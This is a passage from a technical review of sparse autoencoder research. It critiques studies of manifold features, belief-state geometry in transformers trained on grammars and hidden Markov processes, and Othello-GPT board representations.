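Another experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, spanning subspaces of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached that level on nearly all clusters because they could use more latents where needed. But in principle, a TopK SAE with a latent for each end of each axis could reach 80% with $k$ at about a third of the cluster's dimension. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cluster, the largest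 third of each sample's coordinates hold about that much of the variance. The TopK SAEs may have had too few latents or may not have learned these axes.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE for such data. It gives each latent a reference point, measures the distance from the activation to every point, and converts the distances into weights that add up to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster.

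These clusters never occur together, which Hindupur and colleagues list as a limitation. When features add together, reference points have the "red triangle" problem. If two circles are active at once and each is divided into eight tiles, ordinary latents can cover them with 16, but reference points require 64, one for each combination of positions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that when the manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces, reference points that cover the combined data cannot lie near either manifold alone, unless the other manifold comes close to the origin.

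### Forty-eight planted manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million samples, with $k$ from 3 to 25.

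They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same group fires wherever the point is.
- In shattering, each latent fires on its own patch and the patches hardly overlap.
- In dilution, many redundant latents fire together, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

Their score, restricted $R^2$, keeps only $n$ latents and checks how much of one manifold's contribution they reconstruct. If $m_j$ is the true contribution on sample $j$, $\bar{m}$ its average and $\hat{m}_j$ the reconstruction from those latents, then

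$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat{m}_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar{m}\rVert^2}$$

A restricted $R^2$ near 1 when $n$ equals the subspace's dimension is meant to show that the autoencoder has captured the subspace. Restricted $R^2$ peaked near $k = 4$ and fell on both sides. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as shattering at low $k$ and dilution at high $k$.

The score has a flaw that makes the peak hard to interpret. TopK latents almost always have positive activations, and positive combinations of two directions cannot cover a circle centred on the origin. Two latents at right angles explain only half of the circle's variance, and no pair can explain more than three quarters. Three latents could cover the circle, but the procedure selects latents by how much variance their directions explain, ignoring sign. Once two latents span the plane, little variance remains to guide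 the third choice towards the uncovered side. An SAE with perfect latents pointing up, down, left and right could therefore score poorly.

The peak's location at $k = 4$ is also odd. The planted subspaces have 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four manifolds exactly generally takes 10 or 11 active latents. With only four, each manifold gets about one. A good score at this setting more likely comes from a few coarse tiles than from latents that fire together to span a subspace.

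The 48 planted manifolds could have fitted in the space without superposition, because their subspaces have 126 dimensions in total (counting a line segment as one dimension) and the space has 128. The results therefore don't show how well an SAE would do with many more manifolds than the space can hold separately.

### Finding the groups

Even if an SAE represents a manifold well, researchers still have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues group latents whose decoder directions are similar. They tested this with a 64-latent SAE on data from two circles in perpendicular planes of a 10-dimensional space, with one circle active per sample. The decoder directions of the latents that fired lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. Clustering these latents into two groups separated the planes perfectly, and reconstructing the data from each group recovered the two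 circles almost exactly.

This was an easy test, because the planes didn't overlap and the experimenters supplied the number of groups. Grouping by similarity also works only if neighbouring latents point in similar directions. For Mistral 7B, the team linked latents only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5. Neighbouring latents evenly spaced around a circle meet that threshold only if the circle has at least six. Four latents at right angles would span the circle but end up in separate groups.

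Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they fire. They record each latent as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires. A positive $J_{ij}$ means two latents fire together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and a negative one means they tend to exclude each other. Latents that jointly span a manifold should have positive couplings, while latents that tile separate patches of it should have negative ones. The method treats strong couplings of either sign as evidence of a shared manifold.

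On the planted data, the groups matched the true manifolds most clearly at a $k$ of about 8 to 16. That range includes the 10 or 11 latents generally needed for exact reconstruction and is well above the $k$ at which restricted $R^2$ peaks. Bhalla and colleagues report that the groups reproduced the shapes of all eight manifold types.

They also compared grouping methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using three latents for each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperatures). Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the manifolds most clearly, while decoder cosine similarity failed. Nine hand-picked latents are a small sample, but the geometry gives a reason to expect this failure. Two ordinary features that exclude each other, such as "dog" and "cat", could also have a strong negative Ising coupling, so someone still has to check whether the points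 in a candidate group form an irreducible shape.

### Scoring a group of latents

One-direction scores can be high on a circle without being very informative. Suppose the experimenter lists the circle as two features, its horizontal and vertical axes, and the SAE has eight evenly spaced latents at a random rotation. The closest latent to each axis has an average cosine of 0.97 with it, which looks like near-perfect recovery. But the other six latents match nothing on the list, and no single latent gives the value of either coordinate.

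The same figure applies to two SAEs whose tiles differ only by a rotation. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds may explain why different training runs learn different dictionaries. Rotated tiles on a circle can't explain much of the disagreement, since even four latents per circle would give an average cosine of 0.90 between runs. Manifolds with more dimensions, or runs with different numbers of latents per manifold, could have a larger effect.

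A simple alternative is to compare subspaces. If the rows of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the planted subspace, and the rows of $U$ do the same for the span of a group of latents, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert VU^\top\rVert_F^2$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the planted subspace and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the group's span contains the whole subspace. A group of $n$ random latents in $d$ dimensions scores $n/d$ on average, so a large enough group always does well, and the score needs a limit on group size. It also doesn't depend on when the latents fire.

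It also doesn't check positions on the circle. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out that the interesting finding about the days of the week is that they come in order, not that they share a subspace. An SAE's latents could span the right plane and still fail to distinguish Monday from Thursday.

Decoding the angle tests this directly. Engels and colleagues fit a linear probe that maps a language model's activations to $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and a researcher could fit the same kind of probe to the activations of one group of latents. If only one of $N$ evenly spaced latents fires, the average error is $90/N$ degrees, or about 11 degrees for eight latents. The latent's strength shows how far the point is from the centre of the tile, but not which side it is on. If two neighbouring latents fire with the correct strengths, they determine the angle exactly.

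The probe should use only the group under test. A probe with access to every latent could recover the angle even if the SAE had scattered the circle across hundreds of unrelated latents. *DSReg* (2026), which studies a different kind of encoder, reports both MCC and a linear readout from all the learned variables. The readout shows only whether the information is still present. For a circle, a probe restricted to one small group is stricter than this readout but less strict than MCC, because it allows several latents to share the feature, but not the whole dictionary.

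## Transformers trained on formal languages and hidden Markov processes

Researchers who plant a circular feature in synthetic activations choose where it lies, but when a network learns from text, training determines where its features lie. If a formal grammar or a hidden Markov process generated the text, researchers know the generator's exact state at every token, such as how many brackets are open, but not whether the network tracks that state with a counter, a set of thresholds or something else that works equally well.

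### Three grammars and their latents

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three probabilistic grammars, which build strings by repeatedly replacing symbols according to random rules:

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. The natural variable to track is the depth, the number of brackets still open.
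- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with each operator in front of its operands. A counter of the expressions still needed starts at 1, and a token that takes $n$ operands changes it by $n-1$. In "add negate 3 7", the counter goes to 2, 2, 1 and 0, where the expression ends.
- English consists of simple subject-verb-object sentences, with six parts of speech and ten words for each.

The networks had two blocks and 128-dimensional activations, and over 99% of the strings they generated were valid. The team trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first block. They inspected latents by hand, guessed which feature each one tracked, and measured the correlation between that feature and the latent's activation.

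| Language | What the latent tracks | SAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 256 latents, k = 16 | 0.97 |
| Expr | Last token of the string | 1,024 latents, L1 | 0.98 |
| English | Adverbs | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.999 |
| English | Adjectives | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.99 |
| English | Verbs | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.96 |
| English | Conjunctions | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.93 |
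| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 1,024 latents, k = 128 | 0.92 |

These correlations are high, but most of them come from SAEs that were hardly sparse. With $k = 128$, an SAE can use as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Any set of perpendicular axes, with one latent for each end of each axis, would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the sparsity constraint does little to favor particular directions. A comparison with random latents would show how much the SAE's training contributed. The Expr counter is the most convincing entry because only 16 latents could fire at once.

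The table has no entry for nouns or pronouns, although Menon and colleagues write that they found latents for every part of speech. Distinguishing a noun from a pronoun does little to help the network predict the next word, because the same words can follow either. Whether the noun or pronoun was a subject or an object matters more. A latent for "subject" might therefore be closer to the network's own features than one for "noun", even though the grammar lists nouns and not subjects. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that each language may have several equivalent descriptions and that they chose the most intuitive ones.

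### Sensitivity to training settings

The team measured reconstruction by replacing the network's activations with the SAE's output and counting how many of the generated strings were still valid. The table gives the averages for TopK SAEs over all widths and values of $k$.

| Normalisation | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 99.9% | 92% |
| Input only | 50% | 99.8% | 81% |
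| Input and decoder, with an extra bias | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% |

L1 SAEs averaged 33% on Expr without normalisation and less than 7% everywhere else. The latent for the last token in Expr came from an L1 SAE, so Menon and colleagues' conclusion that L1 SAEs consistently fail to find interpretable latents is too strong. The averages also include every penalty the team tried, so a few badly chosen penalties could lower an average even if one SAE did well.

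Hindupur and colleagues reused the English grammar to compare encoders. The parts of speech formed separate clusters in the activations, and TopK again needed a different $k$ for each. Every SAE except their own SpaDE had latents that fired together across parts of speech. The grammar suits SpaDE's reference points because each word has exactly one part of speech.

### Clamping the latents

A latent can correlate with a variable even if the network never uses the latent's direction to represent that variable. To test whether it does, Menon and colleagues fixed one latent's value at every token, passed the SAE's reconstruction to the second block and had the network generate text.

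For Expr, they clamped the counter latent while the network completed strings that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. The network always wrote the correct number of expressions. Some of these trials could not have shown an effect. For example, clamping the latent to zero changes nothing when eight expressions are needed, because the latent is already zero. But clamping it to its maximum should have made the network stop after one expression, and it did not.

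Changing the adjective latent had no effect either. If the network used this latent, a high value should have made nouns more likely, since only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. The team tried 11 values between the latent's maximum and the negative of that maximum, and the mix of words stayed the same.

Menon and colleagues interpret the latents as merely correlational. They may be right, since the second block could identify the word from other directions in the activation. Alternatively, several latents may have carried the same information, so that changing one was not enough. Such redundancy is likely with up to 128 latents active. Clamping can work on an ordinary SAE, as Bricken and colleagues found when they made Arabic text more likely by raising their Arabic latent. Changing the activation along a linear probe's direction would help to distinguish the two explanations.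 If that also had no effect, the SAE would not be the cause of the failure.

### A loss for causal latents

The team then added a term to the SAE's loss that depends on the network's output. For each token, it finds the token in the same string with the most similar latents. If $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the two sets of latents and $g$ is the rest of the computation, from the decoder to the output scores (logits) for the next token, the new term is the mean squared difference between

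$$g\bigl(\lambda l_1 + (1-\lambda)\,l_2\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\,g(l_1) + (1-\lambda)\,g(l_2)$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A 30% mixture of latents should therefore produce a 30% mixture of outputs. This requires no labels.

With this term, clamping had the predicted effects. Adjective latents made nouns more likely, verb latents made verbs less likely, and adverb latents made conjunctions and further adverbs more likely. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words changed. Menon and colleagues take this as a sign that correlated variables are hard to separate. A simpler explanation is that clamping an adjective latent marks every word as an adjective, so even a latent that works properly will produce nouns where the grammar forbids them.

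The method found no such latents for the other parts of speech, and no interpretable ones in Dyck-2 or Expr. The new term rewards latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. In this grammar, adjectives, verbs and adverbs each have a fixed set of possible continuations, so the network can work them out without attention, the part of a transformer that looks back at earlier tokens. Brackets and counters need attention, which is strongly nonlinear. In a check on the adjective latent, changing only the output of the second block's MLP reproduced almost all of the effect of clamping, while changing only the attention output had almost no effect.

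Successful steering is also weaker evidence here than for an ordinary SAE, because the loss trains the decoder to influence the output. The decoder could learn a direction that makes the MLP predict nouns even if the network normally stores "adjective" somewhere else.

### Belief states

In Dyck-2 and Expr, the tokens so far determine the depth or the counter exactly, but in a hidden Markov process they give only partial information about the state. The process moves randomly between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. An observer can at best track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

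*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens (A, B and C), one matching each state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

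Before any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The table shows the update if the next token is B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the probability of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

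In general, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. A belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, then becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional version called a simplex. The beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal inside the triangle.

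### Reading beliefs from a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

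A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where the cycle starts makes the same next-bit prediction whether the first bit is 0 or 1, because the second bit is random, but the network must remember the first bit to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they followed differences in next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

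These beliefs were linearly readable only from all layers together, so an SAE trained on a single layer could not have isolated them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the simplex to build up the beliefs. On that view, an SAE trained on an early layer may capture only a partly computed belief.

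Good prediction does not guarantee a linear representation either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training happened to produce a linear arrangement in their own networks.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens, varying how much the tokens reveal about the state. Linear probes read the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the easy version and 0.78 in the hard one, but control probes on untrained networks did about as well, and a probe on just the last four tokens did as well or better. An untrained network still passes on information about its recent inputs, which is often enough to approximate the belief. The fractal detail that appeared during training on Mess3 is therefore better evidence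 of learning than a high $R^2$ alone.

### SAEs trained on hidden Markov models

Scoring latents against the hidden states themselves would be a mistake, because the text doesn't contain enough information to identify those states reliably. Even an ideal observer identifies the current state only 56% of the time in X's easy version and 38% in the hard version.

X instead grouped the activations into four clusters, matched each to a hidden state, and checked whether moves between clusters followed the true transition probabilities. The table shows the divergence from those probabilities, so lower is better.

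| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| SAE | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Random state labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The SAE did not help in any version. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because X trained only one small configuration, with 128 latents and two passes over about 19,000 activations. The test also assumes that the network's representation falls into four clusters, but beliefs can vary continuously between them.

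*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) scored groups of latents directly against the beliefs. Levinson ran five independent processes at once, three versions of Mess3 and two whose beliefs fill a disk, and combined their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. A small transformer trained on these tokens predicted the next one correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing.

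He trained TopK SAEs with 256 latents and grouped latents whose decoder directions lay close to the same low-dimensional subspace. He then fitted a simplex to each group's part of the reconstruction and used linear regression to find which process's beliefs the group predicted best. In the best setting, five of the six groups each matched a different process. The $R^2$ on fresh data was 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the Mess3 processes and 0.55 and 0.58 for the disks, averaging 0.61.

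This is partial recovery, but it is unclear how much the SAE or the grouping lost, because there is no linear probe score on the whole activation to serve as a ceiling. The training and grouping used no labels, but 0.61 is the best result from a search over several settings, and someone without access to the true beliefs might have chosen a worse setting.

Even in the best group, individual latents responded to more than one process. One fired near the same corner of all three Mess3 triangles and at the centre of both disks. Another covered a complementary region, so the latents tiled the beliefs much as SAEs tile a circle.

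The regression also cannot show that the network represents five separate beliefs. The three Mess3 processes have 27 combinations of hidden states. A network could represent three separate beliefs, which takes six dimensions, or one joint belief over all 27 combinations, which takes 26. The probability of a state in one process is a sum of nine joint probabilities, so a linear regression would succeed in either case. If the network represented the joint belief, an SAE that found it would be correct but might look disorganised when scored one process at a time.

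Levinson also proposes a test for groups of latents that doesn't require knowing the true beliefs. If a group represents a mixture of states, its position in the fitted simplex should predict the network's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. In Gemma-2-9B, five of 13 candidate groups passed in at least one region of their simplex, and none of three random groups did. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, all three random groups would still fail about 29% of the time. An ordinary pair of latents could also pass, since knowing about both "dog" and "cat" predicts the next word better than knowing about either alone.

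### Dense beliefs and sparse latents

SAEs are designed for data where most features are absent on any given input, but the probabilities in a Mess3 belief are never zero. Even after a long run of A's, states 2 and 3 still have a probability of about 0.5% each. If the three probabilities are the features, all of them are active on every token.

The SAE's decoder bias reduces the number of active latents needed. Suppose that the bias sits at the centre of the triangle and three latents point to the corners. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so the SAE can subtract the smallest probability from each. The belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) then needs strengths of 0.30, 0.54 and 0. Two active latents are enough to reconstruct the belief exactly, but each of the three latents fires on about two thirds of all tokens, and their strengths are not the state probabilities. A belief over $n$ states generally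 needs $n-1$ active latents, so larger processes quickly reach the limit on active latents in a typical SAE.

The corners also may not be the right directions. If the probabilities are linear functions of the activation, so are their sums and differences, and a successful regression doesn't favour one set of axes over another. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, although they expect networks to reflect the smallest one. They also caution that one belief state may involve several features and that one feature may appear in many belief states.

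Beliefs can become sparse when the data is a mixture of processes and each text comes from only one of them. Several processes are plausible early in a text, but the probabilities of all but one fall towards zero as evidence accumulates. The belief about the hidden state within the remaining process stays dense. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* predicts features that are "eventually sparse and multi-dimensional", and reports that a transformer learned this geometry. If language models work the same way, an SAE would need a group of latents for each process, and the groups would be sparse only after enough context.

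*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies this kind of test to text closer to ordinary language. A language model writes the text while being steered along one of eight latents from its SAE, and a hidden variable with eight states determines which latent is used at any point. The latents point in nearly perpendicular directions, do not fire together on natural text and measurably change which words the model writes. The experimenters know the model's word probabilities in every state, so they can compute the ideal observer's belief at each token. These beliefs fill a ring-shaped region, with the eight states in order around its rim. However, the eight planted directions belong to the model that wrote the text, and another model that learns to track the hidden variable could represent it along entirely different directions.

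## Sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT

A board game has dozens of variables to track, compared with only a few in the formal grammars and hidden Markov processes. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. Each move places a disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs flip. A game lasts at most 60 moves, and the disc on a square can change colour many times during it.

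Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the squares played, in order, with no rules or board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because when the team retrained the network without any game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on the full test set was still only 0.02%.

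### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues first tried linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. These got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. They also edited activations until such a probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not linearly.

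Linear probes for "black" failed because of how the squares were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so the legal moves depend on whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No weighted sum of "mine" and "black's turn" can express that, so a linear probe for "black" fails even if both facts are stored as directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares mine, yours or empty and found that linear probes then worked. They also controlled the network's predictions by adding and subtracting these directions. With the new labels, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured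 a probe accuracy of 90.8% after the first layer, rising to 99.5% from the sixth layer on.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network contains a second copy of the board. They removed a square's two probe directions from the layer 5 activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. An SAE that misses the square therefore can't have found the same information elsewhere in that layer, although it may have divided up the same directions differently.

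### Nine of 180 board features

In a 2024 report, Robert Aizi used the probe directions as a list of features that an SAE should find without labels. He trained an Othello-GPT with the same architecture but on only 640,000 games, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5% of the time. He then fitted a probe for each square to the activations after layer 6, which gave 192 directions, one for each of three labels on 64 squares.

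Aizi scored every probe direction and latent by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher reading to a random position with a given property than to a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and he set the threshold at 0.9. All the probe directions passed except the 12 for the four central squares, which left 180 for the SAE to match. The threshold is fairly demanding for a sparse latent, because even one that never fires on positions without the property must fire on at least 80% of the positions with it.

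The SAE had 1,024 latents, an L1 penalty and tied weights, so the encoder and decoder shared the same directions. On an average position, about 122 latents were active (the L0), and the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance. Aizi was satisfied with this high L0 because a perfect description of the board would need 64 active latents, one for the contents of each square, plus others for anything else the network represents.

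Only nine latents passed, and all nine detected whether a particular square was empty. The best latent for telling whose disc was on a square scored 0.86, for a corner square. The best score for a non-corner square was 0.83.

Empty squares and the ownership of corner discs are the easiest properties to compute. A square outside the centre is empty if no one has played there, and a corner disc always belongs to the player who placed it because it can't be flipped. To determine who owns a disc on any other square, the network has to account for every flip since the disc was placed.

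Aizi retrained the SAE with ten random seeds to check whether the result was specific to one run. The latents that passed were again concentrated on the ring of squares around the centre and on the corners. Some corner latents now reached 0.9 for ownership, but no others did. The inner-ring squares may be more prominent in the activations because players can use them from the start of the game, but Aizi did not test this.

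He also checked whether latents detected legal moves, since the network has to predict them. Several seemed to, but their activations showed that they were detecting empty squares. A legal move always lands on an empty square, and some empty squares are legal so often that the two properties are hard to tell apart.

The closest latents pointed relatively near the probe directions, but the activations of some were poor classifiers. One of these latents had a clear meaning of its own, firing strongly when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs.

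### The correction and the objections

Commenters suggested that Aizi try earlier layers and separate weights for the encoder and decoder. With both changes, the count rose to 33 of 180. Most of the gain came from the choice of layer, as an SAE on layer 3 found up to 30 features and untying the weights helped only slightly. The SAEs still found almost nothing for the middle ring, the 20 squares between the inner ring and the edge of the board. The comparison with 180 is approximate because that number came from probes on layer 6.

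One objection was that the SAE was trained on too little data. It was trained for four passes over 100,000 games, or about 5 million different activations. A commenter pointed out that this SAE had a much better trade-off between sparsity and error than SAEs trained for a single pass, which suggested that more training would have helped further. They recommended 10 to 100 times as much data. Aizi also had not tested how well the network predicts moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, so it was unclear whether the missing 17% of the variance affected those predictions.

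Others questioned the quality of the network itself. Aizi's probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with 0.5% for those of Hazineh and colleagues. He attributed the network's illegal moves to too little training. Consistent with this, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that a GPT-2 model trained on 2 million Othello games had an illegal-move rate of 10.4%, which fell below 0.1% with the full dataset.

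But a weak network probably doesn't explain the low count at layer 6. A second team had trained SAEs with various widths and L1 penalties on layer 6 of the original Othello-GPT, and reported extremely similar results in a comment. The comment gave no numbers, so it is useful support but not a full replication.

Joseph Bloom, another commenter, questioned the tied weights and the missing decoder bias. He also pointed out that, even with better training, the L1 penalty would favour latents for combinations of properties, such as the "red triangle" latent, and that this can keep an SAE from meeting Aizi's standard.

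Suppose two neighbouring squares are occupied and each disc is independently equally likely to be mine or yours. If the SAE learns a latent for each of the four combinations, no single latent tracks who owns the first disc. The latent for "both mine" fires on only half the positions where the first disc is mine, so its AUROC for that property is 0.75. That latent and the one for "first mine, second yours" would together identify the owner perfectly.

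Bloom therefore predicted that small groups of latents would classify squares well, and hoped someone would test this. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a board reconstruction score that credits such combinations. Bloom also doubted that board squares were the right features to expect.

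### Why the layer matters

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained L1 dictionaries throughout a smaller Othello-GPT, with six layers and 128-dimensional activations. They used the separate output of each attention and MLP block instead of the residual stream, so each dictionary describes what one block adds. The kinds of latent they found changed with depth:

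| Block | Typical latents |
|---|---|
| First layer, attention and MLP | The move just played, sometimes with the direction in which it flips a disc |
| Second to fifth layers | A square holds my disc or the opponent's |
| Sixth layer, attention | A square is empty |
| Sixth layer, MLP | A move is legal |

This order makes sense for a network that has to output legal moves. To determine whether B3 is legal, it must compute whether B3 is empty and whether a line of opposing discs leads from there to one of the mover's own. Once a layer has computed this, the prediction depends on the result rather than the individual squares. An SAE on a late layer should therefore have more latents for legal moves, or for the combinations of squares that determine them.

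One commenter on Aizi's report had found that, in the original Othello-GPT, latents for a single square's contents were rare in late layers and more common in the middle ones, including for squares outside the inner ring. Latents in late layers more often described several neighbouring squares at once. Another commenter reported that interventions on the board directions affected the network's predictions mostly when made in the middle layers.

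Linear probe accuracy instead rises with depth and then levels off, because each layer adds to the residual stream and need not erase what is already there. A probe can read a direction perfectly even if that direction contributes very little to the activation. Training puts much less pressure on an SAE to represent such a direction, because reconstruction error depends on the square of a feature's strength. Leaving out a feature at a tenth of the usual strength adds only a hundredth as much error. The commenter who studied the original network suspected that square features become weaker in late layers, which would explain why probes and SAEs work best at different depths, but gave no measurements.

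He and colleagues report that their dictionaries contain every type of feature that earlier probing had found. This is consistent with Aizi's count, because they could have found latents for "my disc" on some squares and still missed most of the others. They did not count how many squares had a good latent.

### Circuits from dense dictionaries

He et al. used these dictionaries mainly to trace how the network computes its latents. For a given input, an attention block's output is a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens. They held the weights fixed to split a latent's activation into contributions from latents in earlier blocks. For MLPs, they used an approximation that also holds fixed how far each neuron is switched on. This approximation agreed fairly well with the more direct method of removing one latent at a time. Across 180 MLP latents, the two methods' lists of the five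 largest contributors had an average overlap of 0.68 (shared entries divided by distinct entries across both lists).

In one game, they traced an attention latent that describes six squares after White's eighth-move disc has flipped a black one. Three earlier latents contributed most:

- A latent from White's previous turn marked one square as mine. One attention head copied this over unchanged, because White was again the current player.
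- A latent from Black's turn in between marked three squares as mine. A different head brought this over as "the opponent's", because the current player had changed.
- A latent from an early MLP showed that the flipped disc now belonged to White. That MLP had combined three moves on one line, much like a logical AND.

This plausibly explains how the network keeps "mine" and "yours" up to date when they swap after every ordinary turn. But these three latents supplied only a small part of the activation. He and colleagues write that most of the other contributors had the same or a similar meaning, so the full circuit is much more complicated than the example. They claim only to explain the network's behavior on particular inputs.

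The dictionaries were also far denser than those for language models. In the later MLPs, the number of active latents (L0) approached 128, the number of dimensions, whereas Bricken et al. typically had 10 to 20 active latents for a 512-neuron layer. He et al. attribute this largely to the game. A board position does involve many facts at once, since every square always has some content. Without superposition, representing every square would take 124 dimensions, two for each square except the four central ones, which are never empty and need one each. That would leave only four of the 128 dimensions for anything else.

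The way they trained their SAEs made the problem worse. They admit that the sparsity penalty may have been too weak, since reconstruction was nearly perfect and about 75% of the 1,024 latents were dead. The late-layer latents may still be meaningful, but with an L0 near 128, sparsity did little to select them. The same was true of the least sparse SAEs that Menon and colleagues trained on grammars.

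### Later dictionaries

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared SAEs with linear probes in every layer of an eight-layer Othello-GPT. They trained SAEs with ten seeds, selected the 50 latents that best classified a square's contents with an AUROC above 0.7, and counted how often each square appeared. In layer 1, these latents mostly corresponded to corner and edge squares, while in layers 2 and 4 more of them corresponded to central squares. The probes became more accurate with depth but showed no clear spatial pattern like this.

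Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs reveal more distinct and disentangled features than probes do, but their comparison doesn't support this well because the two maps measure different things. The SAE maps count latents that classify a square, while the probe maps count MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine above 0.2 with a probe direction. The 0.7 threshold is also low enough that the "both mine" latent from the two-square example would pass, though it would hardly count as disentangled.

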